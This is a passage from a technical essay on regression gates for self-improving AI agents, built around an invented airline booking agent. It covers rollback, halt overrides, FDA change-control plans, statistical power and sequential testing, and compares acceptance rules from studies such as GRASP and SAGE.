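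When they restored a stored prompt, ρ was 0.95, exactly at the floor, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.038 to 0.038. This is expected because the restored prompt was the same text, but it provides a baseline for judging the alternative.

They then hid the old prompt and had the optimiser write an undo, as a team would have to if it had overwritten its only copy. Three attempts scored 0.90, 0.83 and 0.75, on average 0.16 below the floor of 0.98 for the tasks in that comparison (interval 0.07 to 0.27). An agent that had lost its old prompt would therefore have behaved noticeably differently from before, even after the attempted undo.

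The two results are not directly comparable, since Wang and Qi tested the regenerated prompts on the 30 training tasks. The three prompts were also close rewrites of one another, so they are evidence about only one kind of undo. None went into service, because the gate rejected all three for solving fewer training tasks than the original, although the difference was small enough to be chance. The rejections do show how a team could get stuck with a changed agent. If the old version is gone and the gate rejects every undo, the changed agent stays in service until a person intervenes.

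Even a perfect rollback changes only what the agent does next. In Wang and Qi's airline tests, the three approved prompt edits altered 17% of outcomes beyond the noise. Before subtracting the noise, the edits changed 24%, 28% and 24% of outcomes. Across the three, 20 outcomes went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass, so the average pass rate hardly changed.

Rolling back the agent does not repair those outcomes. If the booking agent cancels the wrong flight on Monday and the engineers restore the old version on Tuesday, the customer still has no seat. The airline needs a list of what the damaged version did so staff can rebook customers and correct refunds. Wang and Qi treat blast radius as a lower bound because it covers only the tasks they ran. They argue that a platform has to track real side effects, such as refunds, at the point where the agent's tools carry them out.

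The airline also has to decide what a stored version contains. The prompt, tool definitions, skills, router and any trained weights belong together, because version 17's prompt may not work with version 18's tools. Memory is harder to restore, and Wang and Qi's four kinds of change do not include it. If the engineers restored last month's notes, they would erase everything customers had told the agent since. They could keep the newer facts and undo only what learning had changed, such as the rule that shortened "4 May" to "4/5", but they would then have to repair the dates the agent had already shortened in its notes.

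The engineers can also set aside the conversations that the damaged version collected, or mark them as failures. If those conversations stay in the store without a label, the agent may learn in the next cycle to treat unconfirmed cancellations as good service.

### Who may approve a change or override a halt

Wang and Qi use recoverability in a rule for changes that may go live without human approval:

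g = 0 and σ ≥ σ_min

The platform must have kept a copy of the old version, and σ, the verifier's measured agreement with a trusted reference, must reach a minimum that reflects the harm a bad change could do. Without the copy, even a strong verifier's occasional mistake could be permanent. If the verifier is weak, the platform could keep replacing the agent and restoring the old version without improving it.

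If either quantity is unmeasured, the platform refuses the change and waits for a person. Wang and Qi distinguish this from a rejection, which means the candidate did worse. A refused candidate may be good, but the platform has no adequate basis for deciding. It records which condition is missing so that a person can see what is waiting and why.

On Wang and Qi's platform, edits to prompts, tool definitions and skills may go live unattended, while weight updates need human approval. The platform could easily undo a weight update, since it keeps the previous add-on weights. Approval is needed because the verifier is a language-model judge, of a type that sometimes gave the same score whatever the input. Wang and Qi tested the rule only for prompt edits, and derived their decisions about weights, tools and skills from the definitions.

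Overriding a halt goes further than approving one change, because the agent keeps learning while a required test is failing. If the confirm-before-cancel test is already failing, the engineers may not notice a second fault in the confirmation step, as with Fowler's failing build.

For the booking agent, the refunds team is a better choice than the engineers whose change failed to decide whether to lift the halt, because it would have to deal with the wrongly cancelled flights. The agent itself should not be able to lift the halt. An override should record the failed test and the reason for the exception, and it should keep the resulting candidate out of service. It should expire after one learning cycle, because a temporary exception with no end date can easily become permanent.

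An override might be reasonable if write-final-answer fails because a few messages are awkward, but it is hard to justify overriding confirm-before-cancel when the agent really did cancel without asking. If the test is wrong, the team should fix it.

### When the test is wrong

A faulty test can halt learning indefinitely. Suppose the booking agent has reached version 22, and another team at the airline renames the log entry for a customer's consent from "agreed" to "confirmed". The scoring program still searches for "agreed". The next candidate, version 23, asks properly before every cancellation, but the program finds no consent and fails all 100 runs in which the customer agreed. Learning halts, and the software restores version 22. That version fails in the same way, so learning stays halted until someone repairs the scoring program, even though nothing is wrong with the agent.

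The restored version helps the engineers find the cause of the failure. If version 22 passes and version 23 fails, version 23 is the likely cause. But if version 22 clearly fails a test that it used to pass, and its stored copy is intact, something outside that copy has probably changed, perhaps the test, the database or the language model behind the agent.

Testing software can also fail without reporting an error. In Wang and Qi's experiments, a simulation that crashed because of an infrastructure fault still appeared in the results, with an empty transcript and no score. They checked every set of runs for these cases before scoring it. A team that requires tests to pass before further learning needs the same check. Otherwise, its engineers may spend a day looking for a fault in the agent when the test server crashed. The crashed run still blocks learning, but the right response is to run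 the test again.

A team may also be tempted to end an inconvenient halt by loosening the test during a repair so that the candidate passes. The refunds team can reduce this risk by correcting only the name of the log entry, leaving the inputs and pass mark unchanged, and having a second person review the change. Version 22 should pass the repaired test, and the old version 18, which actually cancelled flights without consent, should still fail it. If version 18 passes, the repair has made the test too loose.

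### Acceptance criteria with legal force

Medical device makers face a related problem when they retrain a product's AI. In the United States, they generally have to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Alternatively, they can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for the FDA to review before they make the changes. FDA staff explained in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act provides for these plans. If a change follows an authorised plan and meets its performance criteria, the manufacturer does not need to apply again.

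FDA's current guidance for AI-enabled devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects.

In the previous edition, from December 2024, the FDA described how the testing should work. The manufacturer chooses its performance measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance, and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It then compares the modified device with the original device and the most recent version. The comparison with the original can reveal a slow decline. The manufacturer also checks abilities that the change was not supposed to affect, which amounts to a regression test.

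If a change does not meet its criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer records the failure and leaves the change out. The FDA does not also require it to halt all further training. Under the December 2024 edition, the manufacturer may run the performance tests again if it investigates and finds that the cause of the failure has nothing to do with the specific contents of the plan. The investigation has to come first, so the manufacturer cannot simply repeat a test until the change passes.

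The guidance is nonbinding and the plan is optional, but a manufacturer that adopts a plan has to follow it. Departing from it would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, which prohibits putting such devices on the interstate market. The manufacturer also can't freely lower the pass mark after a bad result, because the FDA expects most changes to a plan to need a new application. The airline is much less restricted, since its staff could edit confirm-before-cancel in an afternoon.

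The FDA is willing to consider plans that let software introduce changes automatically, including continuous updates as a device adapts to new data, and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for these changes. But it also recommends limiting a plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A plan could probably cover a router that retrains each month on new messages. An agent that may rewrite any part of its prompt, tools or code would be much harder to describe in advance.

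Few manufacturers have used the option so far. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that the researchers found the process generally accessible to manufacturers with different levels of experience, and concluded that the barriers to wider use remain unidentified.

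## Telling a regression from chance

A failed test can halt all learning, so engineers need to know how often an agent that has not become worse would fail by chance. Huo and colleagues compare such failures to those of "flaky" tests in ordinary software, which pass or fail unpredictably.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' scores vary by chance on 500 programming tasks. They combined three language models with two kinds of surrounding software and two randomness settings, and tested each of the twelve combinations ten times. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent, built on the model Qwen3-32B, solved 26.4% of the tasks in its best run and 21.4% in its worst. A team that tested this agent once before and once after a harmless learning cycle could have seen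 its score drop five points by chance.

An agent's scores can vary even with the randomness turned off. At a "temperature" of 0, a model should always choose the most likely next word, yet the same agent still scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). As Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, a model's answer can therefore depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling at the time. One changed word early on can lead an agent to take different steps, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text.

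### False alarms, missed regressions and the number of runs

The false alarm rate, α, is the chance that a test fails when the agent has not become worse. The missed-regression rate, β, is the chance that it passes when the agent has become worse by a stated amount. Power is 1 − β, the chance of catching that loss. The amount matters because a test that nearly always catches a fall from 90% to 50% may seldom catch a fall from 90% to 88%.

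Suppose the booking agent's memory retrieval finds the right note 90% of the time, and a test gives it 20 requests. If the pass mark is 18, an unchanged agent fails 32% of the time, and an agent that has fallen to 80% still passes 21% of the time. Lowering the pass mark to 16 cuts false alarms to 4% but raises missed regressions to 63%. The team needs more runs to reduce both kinds of error.

If the team treats the old success rate p₀ as known, the number of runs it needs to detect a fall to p₁ is roughly

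n = [(z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

For a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 1.282, the points on a standard normal curve with 5% and 10% of the area above them. Detecting a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80% then takes about 100 runs. The formula is approximate. With 100 runs and a pass mark of 85, the false alarm rate is 4% and the missed-regression rate is 13%, instead of the intended 5% and 10%.

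If the team has to measure the incumbent too, chance affects both scores, and the usual formula gives about 217 runs of each version. The team can store the incumbent's results and run only the candidate. But if the incumbent's stored score was high by chance, every later candidate will look worse than it is.

Smaller losses take many more runs to detect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 750 runs of each version. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, for their 500 programming tasks, detecting a two-point change with 80% power takes about nine full passes, and a one-point change about 36. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so running 50 tests 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

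These formulas also assume that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task tend to have similar results. An agent built on DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the agent would have solved only 0.5% of tasks on all five attempts (0.344⁵). It actually solved 15.5% on all five, because some tasks were easy for it and others nearly impossible. The 200 runs in confirm-before-cancel come from only 40 conversations, so they reveal less about how the agent handles other conversations than runs from 200 different ones would.

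That test, however, allows no failures, so one failure is enough to reject a candidate without any statistics. Statistics are needed to judge whether an agent that already failed sometimes now fails more often, because an apparent increase could be due to chance.

### When the result is inconclusive

A test with too few runs may not show whether the agent meets the required success rate. Bhardwaj therefore adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". His rule uses a 95% confidence interval, a range of success rates that fit the results reasonably well. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

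Suppose the required rate is 85% and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs. Its score is 90%, but the confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. With 90 successes in 100 runs, the interval still starts at 83%. With 180 in 200, the lower end is just above 85%.

In a required-green set, an inconclusive result is not green, so the next learning cycle cannot start. If it counted as a pass, a team could get more candidates through by testing them less. But an inconclusive result isn't evidence of damage, so it is no reason to look for a fault or roll back the incumbent. The software should run more tests, up to a limit set in advance. If the result is still inconclusive at the limit, the team can set the candidate aside and start the next cycle from the incumbent, provided the incumbent is green. Bhardwaj's gate for releasing agents sends inconclusive results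 to a person, on the grounds that teams may accept some of them under human oversight.

Under Bhardwaj's rule for comparing two versions, a candidate fails only if the measured fall in its pass rate is statistically significant and at least as large as a chosen minimum. Suppose that minimum is 10 points, each version gets 217 runs, and the candidate's true pass rate has fallen from 90% to 80%. By chance, the measured fall will be below 10 points about half the time, so the candidate fails only about 50% of the time, not the 90% that Bhardwaj's theorem states. About 40% of the time, the fall is significant but too small and the verdict is inconclusive, so how a team handles that verdict matters a good deal. In the remaining 10%, the candidate passes. A team that uses this rule should set the minimum well below the loss it needs to catch.

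### The cost of requiring every test to pass

If a required-green set has 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, a harmless candidate passes all of them with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. False alarms would therefore stop learning after 64% of harmless cycles. Tests of the same agent often fail together, which lowers this figure somewhat but doesn't solve the problem.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests is allowed 5%/20, or 0.25%. In the 100-run test, this lowers the pass mark from 85 to 81. The chance of a false alarm anywhere in the suite falls to about 4%, but each test now misses a fall from 90% to 80% in 46% of cases instead of 13%. Reaching 90% power would take about 184 runs per test, by the earlier formula.

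Bhardwaj uses a refinement called Holm–Bonferroni, which applies the strictest threshold to the most extreme result and looser ones to the rest. This helps identify failed tests after the first, but it does not make the gate more sensitive, because one failure is enough to stop learning and the first failure still has to meet the strictest threshold, 0.25%.

The team could instead repeat each failed test once with fresh runs and stop the agent's learning only if the test fails again. With the original pass mark of 85, this brings false alarms across the suite down to about 3%, and each test misses 24% of falls from 90% to 80%, which is much better than 46%. It adds few runs because a healthy agent seldom needs a repeat. But the team has to set the number of repeats in advance. If it reruns a failed test until the test passes, with up to five attempts in all, it will miss half of these regressions.

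The airline need not divide the error budget equally among the tests. As with the pass marks, it could be stricter on tests where errors do more harm, and accept more false alarms from those tests.

### Comparing the same cases

When both versions face the same inputs, the team can learn more from each run by comparing them case by case. Kübler and colleagues, at Amazon, did this to check whether making language models cheaper to run had made them worse. They adapted a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, which counts only the cases where one version succeeds and the other fails. Let b be the number of cases that only the old version gets right, and c the number that only the new one gets right. If the new version is no worse, each of these cases is equally likely to favor either version. The test calculates the probability that chance alone would make at least b of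 the b + c cases favor the old version.

Suppose the booking agent's old router gets 190 of 200 messages right and the new one gets 184. If the new router gets seven messages wrong that the old one got right, and one right that the old one got wrong, chance alone would produce a split at least that bad only 3.5% of the time. If those counts are 12 and six, chance would do so 12% of the time. The total scores are the same in both cases, but the first is stronger evidence of a regression.

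By the same reasoning, route-message can fail a candidate that is no worse than the incumbent. It fails any candidate that gets at least three fewer messages right than the incumbent. If eight of the 200 answers changed by chance between two runs of the same router, the second run would fail 14% of the time.

Kübler and colleagues describe a typical case in which both versions are right about half the time and differ on 10% of questions. Treating the two scores as independent would then overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, so a team would need five times as many questions for the same precision. With the paired test, Kübler and colleagues could attribute a fall of 0.79 percentage points in a compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B to real damage, because chance alone would produce a result that lopsided about twice in 100,000 tries.

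They also recommend removing questions on which the two versions are unlikely to differ, since these make the test longer without helping to detect a change. In one benchmark, they could remove almost half the questions and keep most of the useful ones. This advice suits model compression better than a learning agent. The booking agent might handle "Cancel my flight" correctly for months until a learning cycle makes it fail, and a team that had dropped this easy message from its test suite would not notice.

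### Stopping a test early

Fixing the number of runs in advance is wasteful if the result is clear after the first 20. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test, described in his 1947 book *Sequential Analysis*, that checks the evidence after every run and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Bhardwaj applies this test to agents.

To distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one, the test keeps a running score that starts at zero. A failure is twice as likely at 80% as at 90%, so each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693. A success is slightly less likely at 80%, so each success adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118. For a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power, the agent fails the test if the score reaches ln(0.9/0.05), or 2.89, and passes if it drops to ln(0.1/0.95), or −2.25. The test can therefore end after five runs if they all fail, or after 20 if they all succeed.

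Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 runs whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, roughly half the number in a fixed-size test. The average rises to about 80 if the true rate is around 85%, because the results then favor neither rate clearly. A single test can take many more runs, so the team needs to set a maximum. A test that reaches the maximum without crossing either line is inconclusive.

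A team can't get the same reduction in runs by repeatedly checking an ordinary test and stopping when the result looks clear, because each extra check makes it more likely that chance alone will produce a convincing result. Wald's two thresholds already account for a check after every run.

Bhardwaj also proposes a "warm start", which uses earlier test results to start the score partway towards a verdict. His guarantee holds only if those results come from the same version or one with a similar success rate. Using a warm start for a new candidate therefore assumes much of what the test is meant to check.

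### How much AgentAssay saves

Bhardwaj, an independent researcher, combined these methods in a software package called AgentAssay. In March 2026 he reported running 7,605 trials of it on five models, at a total cost of $227. He reports that Wald's test cut the number of runs by 78%, and that the full system cut the cost of a regression check by 100%. Neither figure is a good guide to what a team would save when testing a new candidate.

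The 78% reduction in runs comes from agents that never failed on any model or task, so Wald's test stopped after 22 runs every time. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would sometimes fail and need more runs, and the formulas put its reduction at about half. Bhardwaj's worked example gives an average of 34 runs for an agent whose pass rate has fallen to 80%, but his formula gives about 54.

The 100% saving comes from using stored records of earlier runs instead of running the agent again. This can work for some checks, such as whether past runs broke a rule. But a new candidate has no past runs, and one of Bhardwaj's theorems states that a regression test needs new runs of the candidate even if the team has stored the incumbent's.

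He also reports that pass/fail tests had 0% power while "behavioural fingerprints" had 86%. A fingerprint is a list of numbers describing how an agent worked, such as which tools it used and how long its answer was. No pass rate fell during the experiment, so there was no regression for the pass/fail tests to detect. The fingerprints detected changes in behaviour, which may or may not have been harmful. The results don't include a false alarm rate for the fingerprints. Fingerprints could help engineers decide where to look, but a required test that failed every change in behaviour would also block improvements.

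The comparison includes 250 checks that supposedly used 100 runs each, or 25,000 runs in total, more than three times the number in the whole study. The checks must have shared runs or counted them some other way, but Bhardwaj does not explain the discrepancy. He was still preparing experiments with deliberately damaged agents when he published the report. Until results from such experiments are available, the best support for AgentAssay's sequential testing is Wald's mathematics.

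### What the Go gates let through

The gates in the Go programs show how much depends on where a designer sets the pass mark, which was 100 wins in 200 games in Wu's KataGo and 55% of 400 games in AlphaGo Zero. If each game is an independent win or loss, the chances of passing are as follows:

| Candidate's true win rate | KataGo's gate | AlphaGo Zero's gate |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 9% | Less than 0.01% |
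| 50% | 53% | 2–3% |
| 55% | 93% | About 50% |

KataGo's gate accepts an equally strong network slightly more than half the time because a tie at 100 wins counts as a pass. It rejects most clearly weaker candidates and accepts nearly all clearly stronger ones. AlphaGo Zero's gate almost never accepts a weaker network, but it rejects about half of the candidates whose true win rate is 55%.

AlphaGo Zero's gate required good evidence that a candidate was better, whereas an ordinary regression test passes a candidate unless there is good evidence that it is worse. With few runs, the first kind of gate rejects nearly everything and the second accepts nearly everything. The booking agent's gate could instead require evidence that the candidate is not worse by more than a set margin, which medical researchers call a non-inferiority test. A candidate could then pass without improving in every segment,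 but not just because the test was too small to detect a loss.

### Small losses that add up

A limit on the loss since the previous version still allows a slow decline, as with the booking agent's router. Suppose the gate permits a relative loss of 2% per cycle, and the agent loses that much every cycle. After 20 cycles, it keeps 0.98²⁰, or 67%, of its original success rate, so a segment that began at 90% would be at 60%.

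A gate that permits no loss can have a similar problem because small losses are hard to detect. The first step in this example takes the agent from 90% to 88.2%, and a comparison with 217 runs of each version would miss that drop about 85% of the time. The gate would probably catch one of the later steps, but if the team then rejected that candidate and carried on, the decline would slow but not stop.

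Comparing each candidate with the original version makes accumulated loss easier to detect. After five such cycles, the agent is at 81%. Comparing it with the previous version has only about a 12% chance of detecting the latest loss, while comparing it with the original over the same number of runs has about an 83% chance of detecting the total loss.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in medical software that keeps learning. They call the decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where each new drug in a series can be slightly worse than the last and still pass a non-inferiority test. In their simulations, one simple policy compared each new version with the latest approved one, and another compared it with the first. Neither limited the total number of bad approvals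 over time, and bio-creep occurred regularly under such policies.

A fixed baseline does not protect later improvements. If the booking agent rises from 80% to 95%, it can fall back to 80% and still match version 1. A fixed baseline also does not prevent one of many bad candidates from eventually passing by chance when retries are automatic.

A team can address the first weakness by comparing each candidate with both the original and the latest version, as the FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends. It could also compare the candidate with the best version so far on each segment. The best score is likely to be partly luck, so the team should rerun that version before using it as a baseline. Otherwise, the team will get false alarms about candidates that are just as good.

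To address the second weakness, Feng and colleagues designed policies that limit errors across the whole series of updates. The policies manage an allowance for wrong approvals over time, so a manufacturer cannot get a bad version approved just by submitting enough candidates. In the simulations, they limited bio-creep and still approved most of the useful changes that the simpler policies would have approved. The guarantees assume that the patient population stays the same and that each test uses newly collected data, but a segment test reuses the same inputs every cycle.

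## Whether a gain may pay for a loss

Even if a team could measure every loss exactly, it would still have to decide which losses to accept. The team's acceptance rule settles whether gains elsewhere can make up for a loss, and there are three main kinds:

- The required-green rule accepts a candidate only if it fails no required test.
- A total-score rule accepts any candidate that solves more cases overall than the incumbent.
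- A loss-limit rule also demands a higher total, but it rejects a candidate that loses more than a fixed number of the cases the incumbent solved.

Two invented candidates for the booking agent show how the rules differ:

| Test and pass mark | Incumbent | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| route-message: 190 of 200, and at most 2 fewer than the incumbent | 192 | 197 | 191 |
| fetch-notes: 57 of 60 | 57 | 60 | 57 |
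| make-tool-calls: 48 of 50 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| confirm-before-cancel: 200 of 200 | 200 | 198 | 200 |
| write-final-answer: 47 of 50 | 47 | 49 | 47 |
| Total of 560 | 544 | 552 | 543 |

Candidate A solves ten cases that the incumbent got wrong, but in two runs it cancels a flight without the customer's consent. A total-score rule accepts it because it scores 552 and the incumbent scores 544. The required-green rule rejects it because confirm-before-cancel allows no failures. A loss-limit rule accepts it only if the limit is two cases or more.

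Candidate B gets one fewer message right and improves nothing. It still meets every pass mark, so the required-green rule accepts it, while the other two rules reject it. The required-green rule protects old abilities but does not require progress, so a team that wants every change to improve something has to add that condition.

A total-score rule also treats every case as equally important. With candidate A, some customers get a clearer closing message while others lose their seats.

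### What a rising total can hide

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how many old abilities an agent can lose under a total-score rule. The study used SkillOpt, which repeatedly edits a language model's instruction document but leaves the model unchanged. SkillOpt keeps any edit that raises the average score on a fixed set of validation tasks. Across four models and five benchmarks, accepted edits broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks the agent had already solved. All four models lost the most on OfficeQA, which tests reasoning over documents. Some of these losses were probably due to chance.

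Wang and colleagues replaced SkillOpt's rule with a stricter one. Let w be the number of tasks that only the candidate solves, ℓ the number that only the incumbent solves, and n the number that the incumbent solves in all. The candidate has to meet three conditions:

w − λℓ > 0, ℓ/n ≤ τ, and p < α

The weight λ is at least 1, so a loss counts at least as much as a gain. The cap τ limits the share of solved tasks that an edit may break. The last condition is a paired test like McNemar's. Here p is the probability that a candidate whose gains just balance its weighted losses would do at least this well.

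Candidate A has ten gains and two losses. If λ is 1, p is about 2%, and the candidate passes at α = 5%. If λ is 2, so that each loss counts double, the weighted gain is still positive (10 − 4 = 6), but p rises to about 18% and the candidate fails. Wang and colleagues justify the extra weight by treating an accepted edit as irreversible. A team that stores old versions can undo the edit, but doing so doesn't restore flights that have already been cancelled.

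The stricter rule lowered the share of broken tasks in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and matched SkillOpt in the other. It also gave the highest final score in all 20, averaging 8.73 points more than SkillOpt. Comparing tasks one by one accounted for 6.20 of those points and the statistical test for the other 2.53. So in these experiments, protecting old abilities did not keep the agent from gaining new ones. However, the final scores have no error bars, and the validation tasks were the same for every edit. The test limits the chance of wrongly accepting any one edit, but not the chance of wrongly accepting at least one in a long series.

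A cap on total losses can still let all of them fall in one place. *ESCROW* (2026), which concerns agents that carry out company procedures, describes a gate that sets a floor for each category of task:

PR(new) ≥ (1 − ε) × PR(old), in every category

PR is the pass rate and ε is the permitted relative loss. A large gain in one category cannot offset a loss beyond ε in another, although gains can offset losses within a category. With ε at 5%, the booking agent could fail ten of its 200 confirmation runs and still pass the gate, so the airline would need to set ε to zero for that category. The ESCROW gate also runs only a sample of the older cases each time, so a loss outside the sample can go undetected until a later sample includes it.

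Some losses may be unacceptable however large the gain elsewhere. *ETA* (2026) describes software for agents that act in the physical world, for example by picking up and placing objects. The software compares each update with the current version on held-out tasks, and rejects the update if it makes safety worse or breaks a rule about how the agent may use its tools, whatever else it improves. The zero-failure pass mark on confirm-before-cancel also means that gains elsewhere can't make up for a failure.

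### How GRASP limits losses

*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a loss-limit rule. The system, also called GRASP, improves an agent by editing a library of at most ten written skills. The main benchmark, MedAgentBench, has 300 tasks of ten types, such as finding a patient's results or writing a medication order, on a simulated hospital records server. It measures whether the agent follows the procedures correctly but not the effect on patients.

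GRASP works in batches of 48 training tasks. After each batch, a language model labels every failure by its cause. A label such as "date filter omitted" is more useful than "wrong answer" because it shows what to fix. The model that writes the skills then proposes up to four edits, each adding, changing or removing a skill.

GRASP tests the edits on a probe of 36 earlier training tasks, up to half of which the agent had failed and half of which it had passed. It first reruns the current library on the probe. F₀ is the number of previously failed tasks that the current library now solves, and R₀ is the number of previously passed tasks that it now fails. F(c) and R(c) are the same counts for a candidate c. GRASP accepts the candidate only if

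(F(c) − F₀) − (R(c) − R₀) > 0 and R(c) ≤ R₀

The left-hand inequality requires a net gain. The right-hand one limits losses, so the candidate may fail no more of the previously passed tasks than the current library does.

Suppose the current library solves 3 of the 18 previously failed tasks and fails 2 of the 18 previously passed ones. A candidate that solves 8 and fails 2 has a net gain of 5 over the current library, and GRASP can accept it. A total-score rule would prefer a candidate that solves 12 and fails 3, for a net gain of 9 − 1 = 8, but GRASP rejects that candidate because it exceeds the loss limit.

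If several candidates qualify, GRASP takes the one with the largest net gain. It may also ask the skill writer for a narrower version of an edit that qualified but failed some previously passed tasks. The loss limit restricts how many tasks fail, not which ones, so a candidate could repair two previously passed tasks and break two others. Because the probe changes from batch to batch and training continues after a rejection, the results are about the acceptance rule, not the value of halting training.

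GRASP raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b on MedAgentBench from 40.6% without skills to 88.8%, averaged over five training runs. The best of five rival methods, Evo-MedAgent, reached 67.8%. GRASP also raised the scores of the other four models by 17.2 to 40.3 points.

### Which part of GRASP made the difference

Moll and colleagues removed parts of GRASP in turn and trained gpt-oss-120b again:

| Version | Test accuracy |
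|---|---|
| Full GRASP | 88.8% |
| Net gain required, but no loss limit | 81.8% |
| Only gains counted | 80.2% |
| Skills added but never changed or removed | 80.2% |
| Probe run, but the skill writer picks the edit without its results | 70.8% |
| Probe run, but GRASP picks the edit at random | 67.2% |
| No gate, up to four edits per batch | 63.5% |
| No gate, one edit per batch | 40.1% |

Without the loss limit, GRASP becomes a total-score rule on the probe, so the 7.0-point drop from 88.8% to 81.8% directly compares the two rules. The result favours the loss limit, but the test had only 64 tasks, so the gap is between four and five tasks, averaged over a few runs. The evidence for having a gate at all is much stronger. Accuracy fell by 25.3 points when GRASP applied every proposed edit, and with one unchecked edit per batch, the agent did no better than with no skills.

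The extra computing did not produce the improvement. The versions that ran the probe but ignored its result ran as many tests as full GRASP and still scored 18 to 22 points lower.

Moll and colleagues then gave the same gate to the five rival methods. With the gate alone, every rival improved on familiar types of task, by 1.6 to 15.0 points. With GRASP's full arrangement of up to four proposals per decision, no rival scored above 62.2%, and Evo-MedAgent fell to 55.7% from the 69.4% it had reached with the gate alone. No rival improved on unfamiliar types of task with the gate alone, while GRASP did.

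The researchers conclude that the gate works best on a small library that the agent can revise. The sequential memory and batch memory methods, for example, only add notes. A gate can keep out a bad note, but these methods cannot correct an old note that has become harmful. The drop to 80.2% when GRASP could only add skills supports this explanation, although scores in that version varied a good deal between runs.

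The gate accounts for most of the language model calls made during training. GRASP made about 534 calls per batch, 411 of them for the probe, while the simplest memory methods made 145. In return, the agent's prompt stayed short. The final library had about 5,600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while most rivals had between 34,500 and 53,100.

### Where GRASP gained little or lost ground

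The results were more mixed on MedAgentBench-v2, which has ten new types of task with more steps and more safety procedures. GRASP trained on eight types, and Moll and colleagues kept the other two for testing. The table gives accuracy without skills and then with GRASP:

| Model | Familiar task types | Unfamiliar task types |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.1% → 76.9% | 75.2% → 86.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.4% → 30.9% | 83.6% → 67.0% |
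| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 44.6% → 67.2% | 76.3% → 80.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.5% → 70.3% | 84.9% → 82.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% → 63.3% | 82.7% → 80.0% |

GPT-4.1 gained nothing on familiar tasks, and GPT-5.4 gained little. Both most commonly failed by using up their eight permitted actions while paging through search results, and none of the methods taught them to avoid this.

Three of the five models got worse on the unfamiliar task types. The losses for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 were small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek lost 16.6 points on average, but its scores varied so much between training runs that the size of the loss is uncertain. Four of the five competing methods without a gate scored lower with DeepSeek on these tasks, so the gate may have limited the loss.

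These losses did not count against any edit because the probe contained only familiar types of task. Similarly, if the booking agent's suite has no test for group bookings, a learning cycle can make the agent worse at them while improving its routing, and the loss will not count under any of the three acceptance rules.

Outside medicine, GRASP raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy by 28.4 points on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and by 20.6 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The gain was 5.0 points on database queries and 0.9 on operating-system tasks, and the 0.9-point gain was within the variation between runs. Moll and colleagues suggest that the method needs tasks that recur in similar forms and have results a program can check. Agents that use a computer freely have fewer such tasks.

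### The Two-Gate rule

In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a rule for accepting changes and prove that, under stated conditions, the accepted changes improve the agent on the tasks its users bring. GRASP's loss limit has no such proof. A harness is the software around a language model, including its prompts, tools and code.

Let J be an agent's average score over its users' tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Z be the share of attempts that the current agent fails. Cai and colleagues divide the tasks into a failed group and a retained group. Since an agent may solve the same task on one attempt and fail it on the next, each task can belong partly to both. If the agent fails a task 40% of the time, 40% of the task's weight goes to the failed group and 60% to the retained group. The two shares always add up to the whole task,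 so the change in the average score splits exactly:

J(new) − J(old) = L + (1 − Z) × r

L, the contribution from failed tasks, equals Z times the average change in score on those tasks. The average change in score on retained tasks is r.

The rule limits how far the scores on retained tasks may move. Let D be the average size of those movements, whether up or down, and let δ be the largest value of D that the team permits. If D is at most δ, then r cannot be lower than −δ. It follows that

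J(new) − J(old) ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ

and the new agent must be better on average if L > (1 − Z)δ.

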